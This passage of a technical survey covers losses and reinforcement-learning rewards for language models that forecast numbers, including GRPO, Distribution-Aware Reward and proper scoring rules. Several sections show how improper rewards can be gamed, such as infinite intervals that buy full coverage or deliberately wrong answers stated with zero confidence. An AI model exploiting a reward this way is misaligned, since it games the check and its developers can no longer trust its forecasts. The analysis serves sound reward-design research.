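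Lukasik and colleagues' comparisons are more informative because they separate the effect of the training loss from the effect of how the answer is chosen. A model trained with cross-entropy may predict a good distribution but still have a high squared error if it answers with the most likely value instead of the mean. They tested both ways of answering on Amazon product reviews, training on 10,000 examples per category. The table shows the root-mean-square error in stars for Gemma-2 2B, Google's open-weight model.

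| Training loss and answer | Wireless | Personal care | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, most likely rating | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Cross-entropy, mean rating | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Squared error on a numeric output layer | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| RAFT | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Using the mean helped, especially for music, but most of the gap remained. Training on squared error was clearly better for predicting these ratings, whether the model used digit tokens or a separate numeric layer. RAFT's further advantage seems to come from keeping the pretraining output format, since RAFT did worse than the numeric layer when both started from random weights.

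This is good evidence for a distance-sensitive loss when the user wants one number and squared error is the right measure. It doesn't support using RAFT's probabilities to forecast the spread, because the loss constrains only their mean. Chung and colleagues also trained a model to predict human quality scores for chatbot answers. DIST² Loss raised the model's average accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 75.3% to 85.3%, but a model can pick the better answer even when its probabilities are badly calibrated.

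The main results for these number-token losses measure accuracy, correlation or the error of a single answer, and none tests coverage or compares CRPS on held-out outcomes. Zheng and colleagues come closest by measuring the entropy of the digit probabilities, which was about 0.1 for the model trained with cross-entropy, lower for NTL and above 1 for DIST² Loss. These differences are in the directions expected from the optima derived above, but the increase for DIST² Loss is larger than the optima imply. At α = 0.1, a digit whose value is certain should have an entropy of only about 0.2. The measured entropy is closer to the 1.07 of the soft label alone, so the distance term probably had much more influence in those runs than its default weight implies.

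Entropy doesn't measure calibration, because a forecast should be wider when the question is harder. The papers mostly treat concentration on the correct digit as an improvement, which is reasonable for arithmetic. For example, Zuo and colleagues present Smooth MMD's sharper digit probabilities on clock faces as a sign of a more stable model. In a forecast of next year's revenue, the same sharpness could mean intervals that are far too narrow.

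Yan and colleagues' two-humped data would allow a direct test because the true distribution of every outcome is known. With enough examples, Wasserstein NTL should make the forecasts too narrow and Gaussian labels should make them too wide, while the RPS and Smooth MMD should do neither. With few examples, the ranking is harder to predict because a biased loss can rank first if it reduces noise by more than it distorts the forecast.

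## Rewarding numbers sampled from a language model

Reinforcement learning can use the distance between complete numbers without differentiating through the text. The model writes several rollouts for one question, each ending in a single number, and a program compares each number with the true value. If π(z) is the probability the model gives to a rollout z, and R(z) is the reward, the gradient of the expected reward is

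∇E[R(z)] = E[R(z) ∇ln π(z)].

The factor ∇ln π(z) is the change in the weights that makes the rollout more likely, and the reward only multiplies it. The program can therefore calculate the reward by any method.

Training usually subtracts a baseline from the reward to reduce noise. If the baseline doesn't depend on the rollout, the expected gradient stays the same, because the probabilities of all rollouts add up to 1, so the average of ∇ln π(z) is zero. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the average reward of all the rollouts for the question as the baseline. ReMax uses the reward of the answer the model writes when it always picks the most likely token.

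Rewarding complete numbers avoids a fault of the digit losses. If the true value is 200 and the reward is minus the squared error, 199 gets −1 and 100 gets −10,000. Wasserstein NTL compares digits one at a time, so it doesn't treat 199 as the closer answer.

### Pointwise rewards and lost spread

A pointwise reward grades each sampled number alone. Let r(x) be the average reward for answering x, over everything that might happen. A model that answers x with probability p(x) then has an expected reward of

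Σ p(x) r(x).

The expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so the best policy always gives the answer with the highest r(x). However sensitive the reward is to distance, spreading probability over several answers doesn't increase the expected reward.

For squared error, the cost of spread is explicit. If X is the model's answer and Y the outcome,

E(X − Y)² = (E[X] − E[Y])² + Var(X) + Var(Y).

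The model can't change Var(Y), but it can remove the other two terms by always answering with the mean. Under absolute error, it does best by always answering with the median.

Suppose a parcel takes 2 days with probability 40%, 4 days with 30%, 6 days with 20% and 20 days with 10%. An honest sampler gives these four answers with these probabilities. The table compares its average penalty with that of a model that always gives the best single answer.

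| Penalty | Best single answer | Average penalty for that answer | Average penalty for honest sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5.2 days | 26.6 | 53.1 |
| Absolute error | 4 days | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Absolute error divided by the true value | 2 days | 0.37 | 1.04 |
| Absolute error divided by the forecast | 6 days | 0.60 | 1.04 |

Under squared error, honest sampling always costs exactly twice as much as answering with the mean.

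Developers often add a penalty, weighted by β, for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's starting distribution. This prevents a complete collapse, but the remaining spread depends on β. The best policy is proportional to the starting probability times exp(r(x)/β). If the starting distribution was already right, with a standard deviation of 1, a squared-error reward with β = 0.1 would reduce the standard deviation to 0.22.

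### Dividing by the true value

Relative errors are convenient when the questions have different units, because a 10% error gets the same penalty for a temperature as for a traffic count. But in the parcel example, dividing by the true value moves the best answer from 4 days to 2, the shortest possible time, because the penalty for an error of a given size is ten times as large when the parcel takes 2 days as when it takes 20.

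*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that if a positive quantity has density f(y), the best answer under this penalty is the median of the distribution with density proportional to f(y)/y. This distribution gives small outcomes extra weight, so its median is never above the median of f. Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the outcome makes the best answer the median of a density proportional to y f(y), which is too high.

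His simulation of a volatile asset price shows how far this can go. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and predicted the true mean each day. A "pessimist" predicted 0.05 every day. The pessimist's average percentage error was about one eighteenth of the expert's. (The pessimist also won narrowly on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, because the expert reported means where that measure calls for medians.)

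Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *STReasoner*, used a capped version of the relative error to train an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about networks such as roads and rivers. For a forecast of several time steps, the reward is the average over steps of

1 − min(1, |ŷ − y| / |y|),

where ŷ is the forecast. A forecast with the right number of steps earns a bonus of 0.1, up to a maximum of 1, and valid formatting makes up half of the total reward. The cap stops one wild answer from dominating, but it doesn't remove the bias: in the parcel example, 2 days is still the best answer. It also means that any forecast above twice the true value earns zero. Ni and colleagues add a tiny constant to the numerator and denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, every forecast of a true zero earns nothing, even a correct one.

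Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on forecasts. The model's mean absolute error was 66.7 before this stage. Ordinary GRPO raised it to 70.0, while a version with an extra reward for using the network's structure lowered it to 65.6. Training used relative error and testing used absolute error, which may be part of the reason ordinary GRPO did worse. But only 506 of the 6,593 questions in the reinforcement stage were forecasts, so the experiment is weak evidence about the reward itself. Accuracy on the other tasks clearly rose.

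Replacing the error with a CRPS doesn't make division by the outcome safe. The CRPS is proper, but a weight that depends on the outcome breaks properness, as the earlier example of late shipments showed. *Properization* (2018) states that such a weighted score is improper unless the weight is constant. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, identify the distribution that forecasters should report instead of the true one. With weight w(y), the expected score is

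Σ f(y) w(y) S(F, y),

which is the expected score, up to a constant factor, in a world where outcomes have probabilities proportional to f(y)w(y). A proper score S is therefore smallest when the forecast matches that world. Dividing by the number of days makes w(y) = 1/y, and the best forecast for the parcel becomes 64%, 24%, 11% and 2% instead of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The chance of a 20-day delay shrinks to about a sixth of its true value.

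Selecting training questions by their outcomes has the same effect, because it gives some outcomes a weight of zero. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a forecaster who added 2.5 to every prediction had a mean absolute error of 2.51, compared with 0.64 for a perfect forecaster. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the biased forecaster had the lower error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. Similarly, if a developer drops every question with a true value of zero because relative error is undefined there, the model learns to treat zero as impossible.

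One simple fix is to divide the error by a scale known before the outcome, such as the last recorded value. The other, for positive quantities, is to use the absolute difference between the logarithms of the prediction and the outcome. This measures relative error, and the best single answer is the ordinary median because taking logarithms preserves order.

### From digit losses to whole-number rewards

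Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, tested whether rewarding the complete number works better than applying losses to its digits. They started with digit decoders like Song and Bahri's, trained with cross-entropy. They then fine-tuned copies with NTL, with DIST² Loss, or by reinforcement learning with the negative squared error as the reward.

The first test covered 100 tabular tasks. The models had no pretraining on text. They wrote eight binary digits and sampled 16 rollouts per input during reinforcement learning. The final prediction was the mean of 128 samples.

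| Training after cross-entropy | Root-mean-square error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.767 |
| Wasserstein NTL | 0.531 | 0.769 |
| DIST² Loss | 0.581 | 0.733 |
| Squared-error reward, GRPO | 0.527 | 0.774 |
| Squared-error reward, ReMax | 0.515 | 0.773 |

ReMax lowered the error by 3.3%, while the digit losses barely reduced it or made it worse. Chen and colleagues found that GRPO did less well with decimal digits mainly because it divides rewards by their spread within each group.

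The second test used a pretrained model that reads a program's code and predicts the program's memory use or running time. Rewarding the model with ReMax raised the rank correlation from 0.935 to 0.967 for the memory use of Python programs, and from 0.536 to 0.598 for the latency of kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor). Further cross-entropy training gave correlations of 0.913 for memory use and 0.555 for latency.

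On kernel latency, the reward also prevented very large errors. Further training with cross-entropy raised the root-mean-square error from 1.1 to 16, and training with DIST² Loss raised it to 560, while the rewarded model stayed at 1.1. Measuring distance between entire numbers should help most on this kind of task, because one wrong exponent digit can change an answer by orders of magnitude. However, the rewarded model's predictions explained none of the variance in latency, so it had learned to rank the kernels better without predicting the extreme values.

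The reward in this second test compared values after a transformation that gave the training targets a bell-shaped distribution. The transformation reduces the influence of outliers, but it also changes the best answer to the number whose transformed value equals the mean of the transformed outcomes. With a logarithm, for example, the best answer would be the geometric mean.

As expected, the answers became less varied as they became more accurate. On the tabular tasks, the entropy of the output distribution fell by more than half. Chen and colleagues also sampled k answers and measured the error of the one closest to the true value. The rewarded models had lower error with one answer, but the original model had lower error as k grew. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning makes the distribution too sharp and harms its calibration.

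They also report that the rewarded model's distribution was closer to the true value in Wasserstein distance on most tasks. But that distance rewards false certainty, as it does in Wasserstein NTL, so a smaller distance doesn't show that the distribution got better.

In longer forecasts, it is harder to tell which part of an answer earned the reward. *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (2026) describes a model that generates several days of weather as tokens. The method samples a tree, in which several continuations share the same first days, and compares only branches that start from the same point. This gives a more precise signal for each day than applying the whole forecast's reward to every day, which would fail to separate good early choices from bad late ones. However, the method still rewards each trajectory separately, so it gives no credit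 for spread between trajectories.

### Scoring the rollouts as a group

Distribution-Aware Reward (DAR) restores the credit for spread by scoring all the rollouts for a question together. In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) sample K = 12 numbers x₁, …, x₁₂ and treat them as a forecast that gives each number equal probability. The group's reward R is the negative of this forecast's plain CRPS, so it falls with the average distance to the truth and rises with the credit for spread.

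Giving every rollout this same reward would be useless in GRPO. Each one would equal the group's average, so subtracting the average would leave zero. DAR instead gives rollout k the difference that it makes to the group,

Rₖ = R − R₋ₖ,

where R₋ₖ is the reward of the group without it.

Park and colleagues illustrate this with a true value of 5 and three rollouts, 3, 4 and 8. The average distance to the truth is 2 and the credit for spread is 1.11, so the CRPS is 0.89. Removing the 3 would raise the CRPS to 1.00, so the 3 receives a reward of 0.11. Removing only the 4 or only the 8 would raise it to 1.25, so each of these receives 0.36.

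| Rollout | Squared-error reward | DAR credit | Credit with the fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 0.11 | −0.33 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| 8 | −9 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

Under squared error, the 8 is the worst answer, and training makes it less likely. Under DAR, it gets as much credit as the 4 because it is the only answer above the true value. After GRPO subtracts the average credit of 0.28, the 3 becomes less likely, and the 4 and the 8 become more likely.

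The last column replaces the plain CRPS with the fair CRPS, which corrects for the small number of draws. The three rollouts together now score 0.33. Removing either the 3 or the 4 would leave one rollout on each side of the truth, and that pair would score zero, so the 3 and the 4 both receive negative credit. The 8 receives all the positive credit.

A little algebra explains both columns. Once GRPO has subtracted the average, a rollout's DAR credit depends only on

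(average distance to the other rollouts) − (distance to the truth).

For 3, 4 and 8 this gives 1, 1.5 and 1.5. The fair version multiplies the first term by (K − 1)/(K − 2). This factor is 2 for three rollouts but 1.1 for twelve, so the two versions usually give similar credits.

The expression also shows why a model can keep a spread of answers that matches the true uncertainty. If the model samples from the true distribution, another rollout is on average as far from any number x as the outcome is, so the two terms cancel for every x and the reward favours no answer over the others. A pointwise absolute-error reward has only the second term, which always favours the median.

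### Is the gradient unbiased?

Leaving one rollout out introduces no bias, because R₋ₖ is a valid baseline. It depends only on the other 11 rollouts, which the model samples independently of rollout k. Given those 11, it is a constant, so

E[R₋ₖ ∇ln π(zₖ)] = R₋ₖ E[∇ln π(zₖ)] = 0.

Subtracting R₋ₖ therefore reduces noise without changing the expected gradient of R.

However, R is the plain CRPS of a finite group, which gives too little credit for spread. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the bias vanishes as K grows. GRPO's subtraction of the average credit makes it slightly worse. The average includes rollout k, so it isn't a valid baseline, and R cancels out of the difference:

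Rₖ − average of all Rⱼ = (average of all R₋ⱼ) − R₋ₖ.

The expected gradient is then that of the plain CRPS for 11 rollouts instead of 12. For a normal outcome, the best standard deviation under that score is 0.84 times the true one, and a nominal 90% interval contains the outcome 83% of the time. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the credits, which changes the gradient again.)

With the fair CRPS, the credits always add up to zero, so subtracting their average changes nothing and the 16% narrowing disappears. But its trouble with ties also affects the credits. In the earlier example of seven answers of 20 and one of 900, all eight get a credit of zero. The almost fair CRPS would fix this. Park and colleagues use neither version in their experiments.

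### Results on code and molecules

Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to predict the latency of GPU kernels and the peak memory of Python programs from their code, and to predict three chemical properties of molecules from text descriptions. They compared DAR with supervised fine-tuning on cross-entropy and with GRPO using the negative squared error as the reward. They used the mean of 32 samples as the prediction.

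| Task and measure | Cross-entropy | Squared-error reward | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel latency, rank correlation | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Peak memory, rank correlation | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Solubility, root-mean-square error | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.871 |
| Hydration energy, root-mean-square error | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.360 |
| Lipophilicity, root-mean-square error | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.776 |

DAR was best on all five tasks, though its lead on solubility was negligible. A specialised model that uses the three-dimensional structure of molecules still did much better on the chemical tasks, with errors of 0.788, 1.480 and 0.603. The squared-error reward, which had helped in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, was no better than cross-entropy on three of the five tasks. Computing DAR's rewards took only 0.08 seconds of a 208-second training step.

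The calibration results appear to favour DAR even more, but Park and colleagues measured coverage after recalibrating the variance of every method's forecasts. The coverage of 90% intervals then differed from 90% by an average of 0.03 for DAR, compared with 0.15 for cross-entropy and 0.42 for the squared-error reward. Because of the recalibration, the test mainly shows whether a model's spread is larger on the questions where its errors are larger. This is useful to someone who will apply the same correction, but it doesn't show that the sampled answers have the right spread without it.

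The raw spread was much too small. In a calibrated forecast, the root-mean-square error should be close to the typical standard deviation of the samples, or somewhat above it if some questions are much harder than others. The next table shows the ratio of this error to the typical standard deviation.

| Task | Cross-entropy | Squared-error reward | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 5.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
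| Hydration energy | 8.7 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Lipophilicity | 3.7 | 14.7 | 6.1 |

DAR avoided the near-collapse that squared error caused, but its errors were still three to eight times as large as its spread implied. On lipophilicity it was more overconfident than cross-entropy. The small-sample bias explains only about 16% narrowing. Repeated training on the same examples may explain more. On the code tasks, 300 updates with 256 questions each would use each of the 6,000 training examples about 13 times. If a model memorizes the training answers, the CRPS correctly rewards narrow forecasts on those questions, and the model's forecasts on new questions become narrow too.

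On the raw CRPS, which needs no recalibration, DAR beat cross-entropy by about 1% to 9% on four tasks. The exception was kernel latency, where cross-entropy scored 0.307, DAR 0.339 and the squared-error reward 0.411. DAR's forecasts were about a third as spread out as the cross-entropy model's, so a few kernels with extreme latencies made its score much worse. Park and colleagues note that DAR moves slightly ahead if they leave out the worst 2% of examples. But a forecast's spread should account for rare large errors, and removing cases after seeing the outcomes can cause the problem that Lerch and colleagues describe.

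### What caused the gain?

DAR changed the score, the credit assignment and the spread of the rollouts at the same time. Park and colleagues tested several alternatives that separate these changes.

| Method | Kernel latency, rank correlation | Hydration energy, error | Lipophilicity, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error reward | 0.60 | 2.561 | 0.822 |
| Squared-error reward plus a bonus for variance | 0.59 | 2.388 | 0.807 |
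| Log-likelihood with leave-one-out credit | 0.63 | 2.368 | 0.797 |
| CRPS with a group-mean baseline | 0.62 | 2.374 | 0.781 |
| DAR | 0.66 | 2.360 | 0.776 |
| Separate numeric output, Gaussian log-likelihood | 0.57 | 3.389 | 0.910 |
| Separate numeric output, Gaussian CRPS | 0.58 | 2.866 | 0.907 |

The CRPS alone can't be the explanation, because a separate numeric output trained on it did worse than the squared-error reward on all three tasks. That comparison isn't entirely fair to the CRPS, though. In the basic numeric-output baseline, the researchers froze the language model and trained only a small network on top of it, and if they did the same here, these outputs had much less capacity to adapt. The two Gaussian rows give a cleaner comparison of the scores themselves. The CRPS and the log-likelihood were almost equal on two of the tasks, and the CRPS did better on hydration energy.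 But on peak memory, which isn't in the table, its rank correlation was 0.67, against 0.78 for the log-likelihood.

Keeping the rollouts' predictions spread out seems to matter most for hydration energy, where a simple variance bonus achieved 86% of DAR's improvement over the squared-error reward, and leave-one-out credit with log-likelihood achieved 96%. On kernel latency, the variance bonus didn't help, and the log-likelihood version achieved half of the improvement. Combining the CRPS with leave-one-out credit worked best everywhere, but the part of the improvement that depends on the CRPS was often small.

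Averaging the samples probably explains why better spread led to better point predictions. In the example with 3, 4 and 8, the mean is exactly 5, while 3 and 4 alone would average 3.5. Errors on opposite sides of the truth cancel, and a reward that keeps some answers on each side makes this more common. In the kernel-latency runs, the share of questions with rollouts on both sides of the truth rose from 37.7% to 53.6%. (With 12 draws from a calibrated distribution it would be about 85%, since the outcome is equally likely to take any of the 13 positions in the combined ranking. This is another sign that the forecasts were too narrow or off-centre.)

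DAR's rank correlation on kernel latency improved with more rollouts, up to a point. It was 0.59 with 4 rollouts, no better than the squared-error reward with 12, and rose to 0.65 with 8 and 0.66 with 12 or 24. With 4 rollouts, the plain CRPS credits only two thirds of the spread after GRPO's subtraction, so the fair version might do better there.

In a separate comparison on solubility, letting the model reason first during DAR training raised the error from 0.73 to 1.01 and lengthened responses from 7 tokens to about 2,600. The reasoning model's answers also varied less.

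These tasks also make more sense as regression than as forecasting. Each molecule or program has one recorded value, so a perfect model's predictions would need no spread. Park and colleagues present DAR on these tasks as a better training signal for reaching a single right answer. Only their synthetic task has outcomes that are random by design, drawn from a known mixture of two bell curves. On that task, DAR had the best rank correlation among the language-model methods, but a small ensemble of Gaussian networks had a lower error. Park and colleagues plotted the spread of the forecasts for this task but scored them only on root-mean-square error and rank correlation, neither of which measures how close the sampled distribution came to the known one.

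## Rewarding a distribution the model writes out

A model can also state its uncertainty in its answer. After reasoning about a parcel, it might write "2 days 40%, 4 days 30%, 6 days 20%, 20 days 10%", a list of quantiles, or a 90% interval from 2 to 20 days. Each rollout then contains a complete forecast, so a program can grade each one on its own with a proper score. Training still favours giving the single best answer every time, but this collapse does no harm because the best answer is now a distribution that reflects the model's actual uncertainty.

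### Internal, sampled and stated distributions

A reward for written forecasts applies to the distribution the model states, not the distribution of its sampled answers. Both come from the model's internal state, the numbers its layers compute as they process the question. A third distribution is the best forecast someone could make by reading that internal state perfectly.

In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) showed that Llama-2-7B's internal state contains much of the information about its sampled distribution before the model writes a digit. They gave the model lists of numbers to continue and drew 100 continuations of each. They trained small networks, called probes, to use the internal state to predict the statistics of those continuations. The probes got the order of magnitude right more than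 90% of the time and also recovered the median and the spread. But the probes learned from the model's samples, so the result doesn't show that the internal state supports good forecasts of real outcomes. Training probes on real outcomes would test that.

The distribution a model states can be far from the one it samples from. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described distributions to a small Qwen model and asked it to draw from them. For five of six common families, the model named the distribution and its parameters correctly at least 90% of the time, but its samples fit that distribution poorly. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

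Arabi and colleagues corrected the samples by rewarding each rollout with outcome x by

2(q(x) − share of the other rollouts with outcome x),

where q(x) is the target probability. If 43 of 64 rollouts are heads, each of these earns 2(0.005 − 42/63) = −1.32, and each tails earns 1.36. Training reduced the probability of heads to 4.1%, which is still eight times too high. This reward ignores distance and needs a known target distribution, which a forecaster doesn't have.

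"Honest" therefore means something different for each distribution, and different rewards act on them.

| Distribution | What makes it honest | What training acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the internal state | Nothing, because it isn't a report | Any training that improves the evidence or the reasoning |
| Sampled | Repeated answers are as frequent as the supported distribution implies | A reward for the group of rollouts, such as Distribution-Aware Reward |
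| Stated | The written probabilities equal the supported ones | A proper score of each written forecast |

A model's stated distribution can agree with its sampled distribution even when both are wrong. A proper score compares the stated distribution with real outcomes, so it rewards accuracy rather than agreement with the samples.

The model may also write out different distributions in separate runs. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), a study of confidence intervals, argues that the model should then report the average over its possible runs. Suppose the distribution from each run has a standard deviation of 1, and the means also vary across runs with a standard deviation of 1. The average distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the distribution from each run is overconfident by this definition.

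Rewarding the stated distribution can also improve the evidence the model gathers for it. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the 106-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air to search dated news and state probabilities for the possible outcomes of an event. The reward was the negative Brier score, with penalties for format errors. Training lowered the Brier score on 230 later events from 0.731 to 0.626, but only to 0.668 when it used a single date per event instead of several.

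Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, from misjudging the evidence it has. To measure progress on each, they gave several models two sets of articles, one that the forecaster found before training and one that it found after. The second set improved every model's Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. With the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from judging the evidence better. The outcomes were categories, so the experiment doesn't test sensitivity to distance.

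### Scores for bins, quantiles and intervals

The right reward depends on what the model writes. Each proper reward below is minus the named score.

| Format | Proper score | Best report | Improper reward and how to exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of fixed bins | RPS | True bin probabilities | Probability of the true bin: put 100% on the likeliest bin |
| Quantiles | Sum of pinball losses | True quantiles | Minus each quantile's absolute error: write the median every time |
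| 90% interval | Interval score | 5% and 95% quantiles | Coverage: write an enormous interval |

If a model writes its quantiles out of order, software can sort them before scoring. Sorting never raises the sum of the pinball losses.

For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome y to the nearest end, if y is outside).

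The interval score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the levels α/2 and 1 − α/2, so the best 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. The score is proper, but it doesn't train the rest of the distribution.

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *QuantSightBench* that an interval from minus infinity to infinity always achieves perfect coverage. Penalising any departure from 90% coverage over a batch doesn't rule out such intervals, because a model can reach 90% by writing infinite intervals for nine questions out of ten and a zero-width interval for the tenth.

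Penalizing an interval's width helps only if the penalty for a miss grows with the distance between the outcome and the interval. Suppose the reward is 1 for an interval that contains the outcome, minus 0.1 per unit of width. If the outcome is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the interval with the highest expected reward has 90% coverage. With a standard deviation of 3, the best interval has only 55% coverage, and with a standard deviation of 5, it has zero width. The model would therefore learn to give its narrowest intervals when the outcome is most uncertain.

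Developers often limit the logarithmic score so that one outcome can't produce an infinite penalty, but this can also make the score improper. Ye and colleagues show that this happens when only the probability of the actual outcome is raised to a minimum, such as 0.1%. With that minimum and two possible outcomes, a model scores better on average by claiming certainty than by reporting its honest probabilities whenever the unlikely outcome has a chance below about 0.27%. The problem could be worse with a hundred bins, because many of them may deserve such small probabilities. Raising all the low probabilities and rescaling the distribution to add up to 1 before scoring it avoids giving full credit for false certainty.

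### Adding a reward for the right answer

Developers may want to reward the model when its most likely bin is correct, as well as scoring the full distribution. If the distribution's score is strictly proper, adding this reward keeps the honest distribution the only optimal report. Let q be the true distribution and p the stated one. If the model earns 1 when the top bin of p is correct, its expected reward from this term is the true probability of that bin. This is at most the largest probability in q, and the honest report p = q reaches that maximum.

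The top-bin reward is therefore proper, but any distribution with the right top bin earns the same expected reward. Adding a strictly proper score removes those ties. The honest report maximises the expected value of both parts, and every other report has a lower expected value on the added score, so the total is strictly proper for any positive weights.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a similar sum for models that write one answer and a confidence c in it. The reward is

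C − (c − C)²,

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence is p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct.

The choice of score matters more here than for a full distribution, because the model chooses the answer on which its confidence is graded. With the logarithmic score in place of the squared error, the expected reward for an honest confidence is

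p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so it has a higher expected reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded score avoids this if correctness has enough weight. A model that states probabilities for every bin can't exploit the logarithmic score this way, because it doesn't choose which outcome counts.

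Their experiments used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the calibration error was 0.03 with the combined reward and 0.37 with the correctness reward alone. Accuracy was 62.1% with the combined reward and 63.0% with correctness alone. On six other data sets, the calibration error was 0.21 with the combined reward, 0.46 with correctness alone, and 0.40 before training.

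This format is a poor fit for numeric forecasts. If no single value has more than a 5% chance, even the best answer earns an expected reward of at most 0.0025, and a calibrated confidence of 5% doesn't show how widely the other values are spread. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) extends the method to probabilities over all possible answers, with a strict penalty for invalid distributions. This suits numeric forecasting better, but numeric bins also have an order.

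### GPU Forecasters: Brier against CRPS

In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether using that order improves training. Their model predicts how much faster a new GPU kernel will run than a reference kernel. A search for fast kernels can then measure only the most promising candidates on a real GPU.

The model reads the code of both kernels and a description of the hardware, reasons briefly, and writes probabilities for eight ordered bins. The boundaries are at 0.25, 0.5, 0.71, 1, 1.41, 2 and 4 times the reference's speed. Khan and colleagues trained three copies of GPT-OSS-20B, each with one of these rewards:

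- **Correctness:** 1 if the predicted bin is right, otherwise 0.
- **Correctness and Brier:** the same, plus 1 − ½ Σ (p_b − o_b)².
- **Correctness and CRPS:** the same, plus 1 − (1/7) Σ (Fₖ − Oₖ)².

The CRPS here is the RPS divided by 7, the number of boundaries. By the argument above, both combined rewards are strictly proper.

The test used 480 kernels from six tasks. Recovered speed-up measures how useful a forecast is for the search. To calculate it, the researchers ranked the kernels by expected speed-up, took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, compared the fastest kernel in each selection with the fastest overall, and averaged the five percentages. Forecast error is the average gap between the measured speed-up and the value assigned to the predicted bin. The untrained model recovered 82.88%, with a calibration error of 0.441 and a forecast error of 0.643. The table shows changes from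 these values.

| Reward | Recovered speed-up (points) | Calibration error | Forecast error | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −1.29 | −0.031 | +0.118 | −812 |
| Correctness and CRPS | −1.05 | −0.025 | +0.100 | +184 |
| Correctness and Brier | +2.06 | −0.106 | +0.130 | −982 |

The distance-sensitive reward, the CRPS, did no better than correctness alone on calibration and only slightly better on recovered speed-up. The Brier reward beat both. Over the full range of measurement budgets, the average change was −0.01 points with the CRPS and +2.10 with the Brier score. The CRPS did best only on forecast error, which worsened under every reward but least under the CRPS. Khan and colleagues call the result unexpected. It is the clearest published case in which making a language model's reward distance-sensitive did not help.

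They then used the Brier-trained model in a real search that proposed four times as many kernels and measured only the top quarter. With the same number of measurements, this search matched or beat an ordinary one on four of the six tasks. They did not run the search with the CRPS-trained model.

The experiment doesn't identify the cause, so the following explanations are conjectures.

Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each reward had only one training run of 20 updates. Each update used eight groups of eight rollouts, so a run covered at most 160 kernel comparisons. The untrained model's recovered speed-up had a standard deviation of 3.85 points over three rounds of sampling, which is larger than any change in it from training. The drop of 0.106 in calibration error is less likely to be sampling noise, because the untrained model's standard deviation on that measure was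 only 0.011. A second training run could still give a different result.

**Reward scale.** Dividing by 7 makes the CRPS weak next to the correctness reward. Suppose the true chances are 60% for bin 5 and 40% for bin 6. Claiming certainty about bin 5 instead of reporting these chances lowers the expected reward by 0.16 under the halved Brier score but by only 0.023 under the scaled CRPS. When the two plausible bins are neighbours, the incentive against overconfidence is exactly seven times weaker under the scaled CRPS. This would explain why the CRPS run so closely resembled the run that rewarded correctness alone. Training again without the division by 7 would test this explanation.

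The calibration error depends only on whether the top bin is exactly right, so a near miss gets no credit. That favours the Brier score over the CRPS when forecasts are imperfect. It can't explain the difference in recovered speed-up, though, because expected speed-up depends on how far apart the bins are. The CRPS may have done worse there because it counted every boundary equally. The goal of the search is to find the fastest kernels, so distinguishing slow kernels from each other is of little use.

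The researchers chose up to ten test kernels per outcome bin for each task, so that the eight bins were about equally common. They assembled the training comparisons differently, so a model that correctly learned the training frequencies could look miscalibrated on the test. This affects all three rewards, and its effect on their ranking is unknown.

### Five proper scores on yes-or-no questions

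Training with different proper scores can produce different forecasters even when distance plays no part. With only two outcomes, the RPS is the squared error of one probability, so sensitivity to distance makes no difference. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five strictly proper scores on two-outcome questions in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others.

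Besides the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores, they used two from the beta family. A proper score for yes-or-no forecasts can be thought of as a weighted sum over decision thresholds, such as "carry an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 20%". The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while Beta(2,8) gives more weight to low thresholds and Beta(8,8) to those near 50%.

Lower is better in every column below, with the sign of the logarithmic score changed to match.

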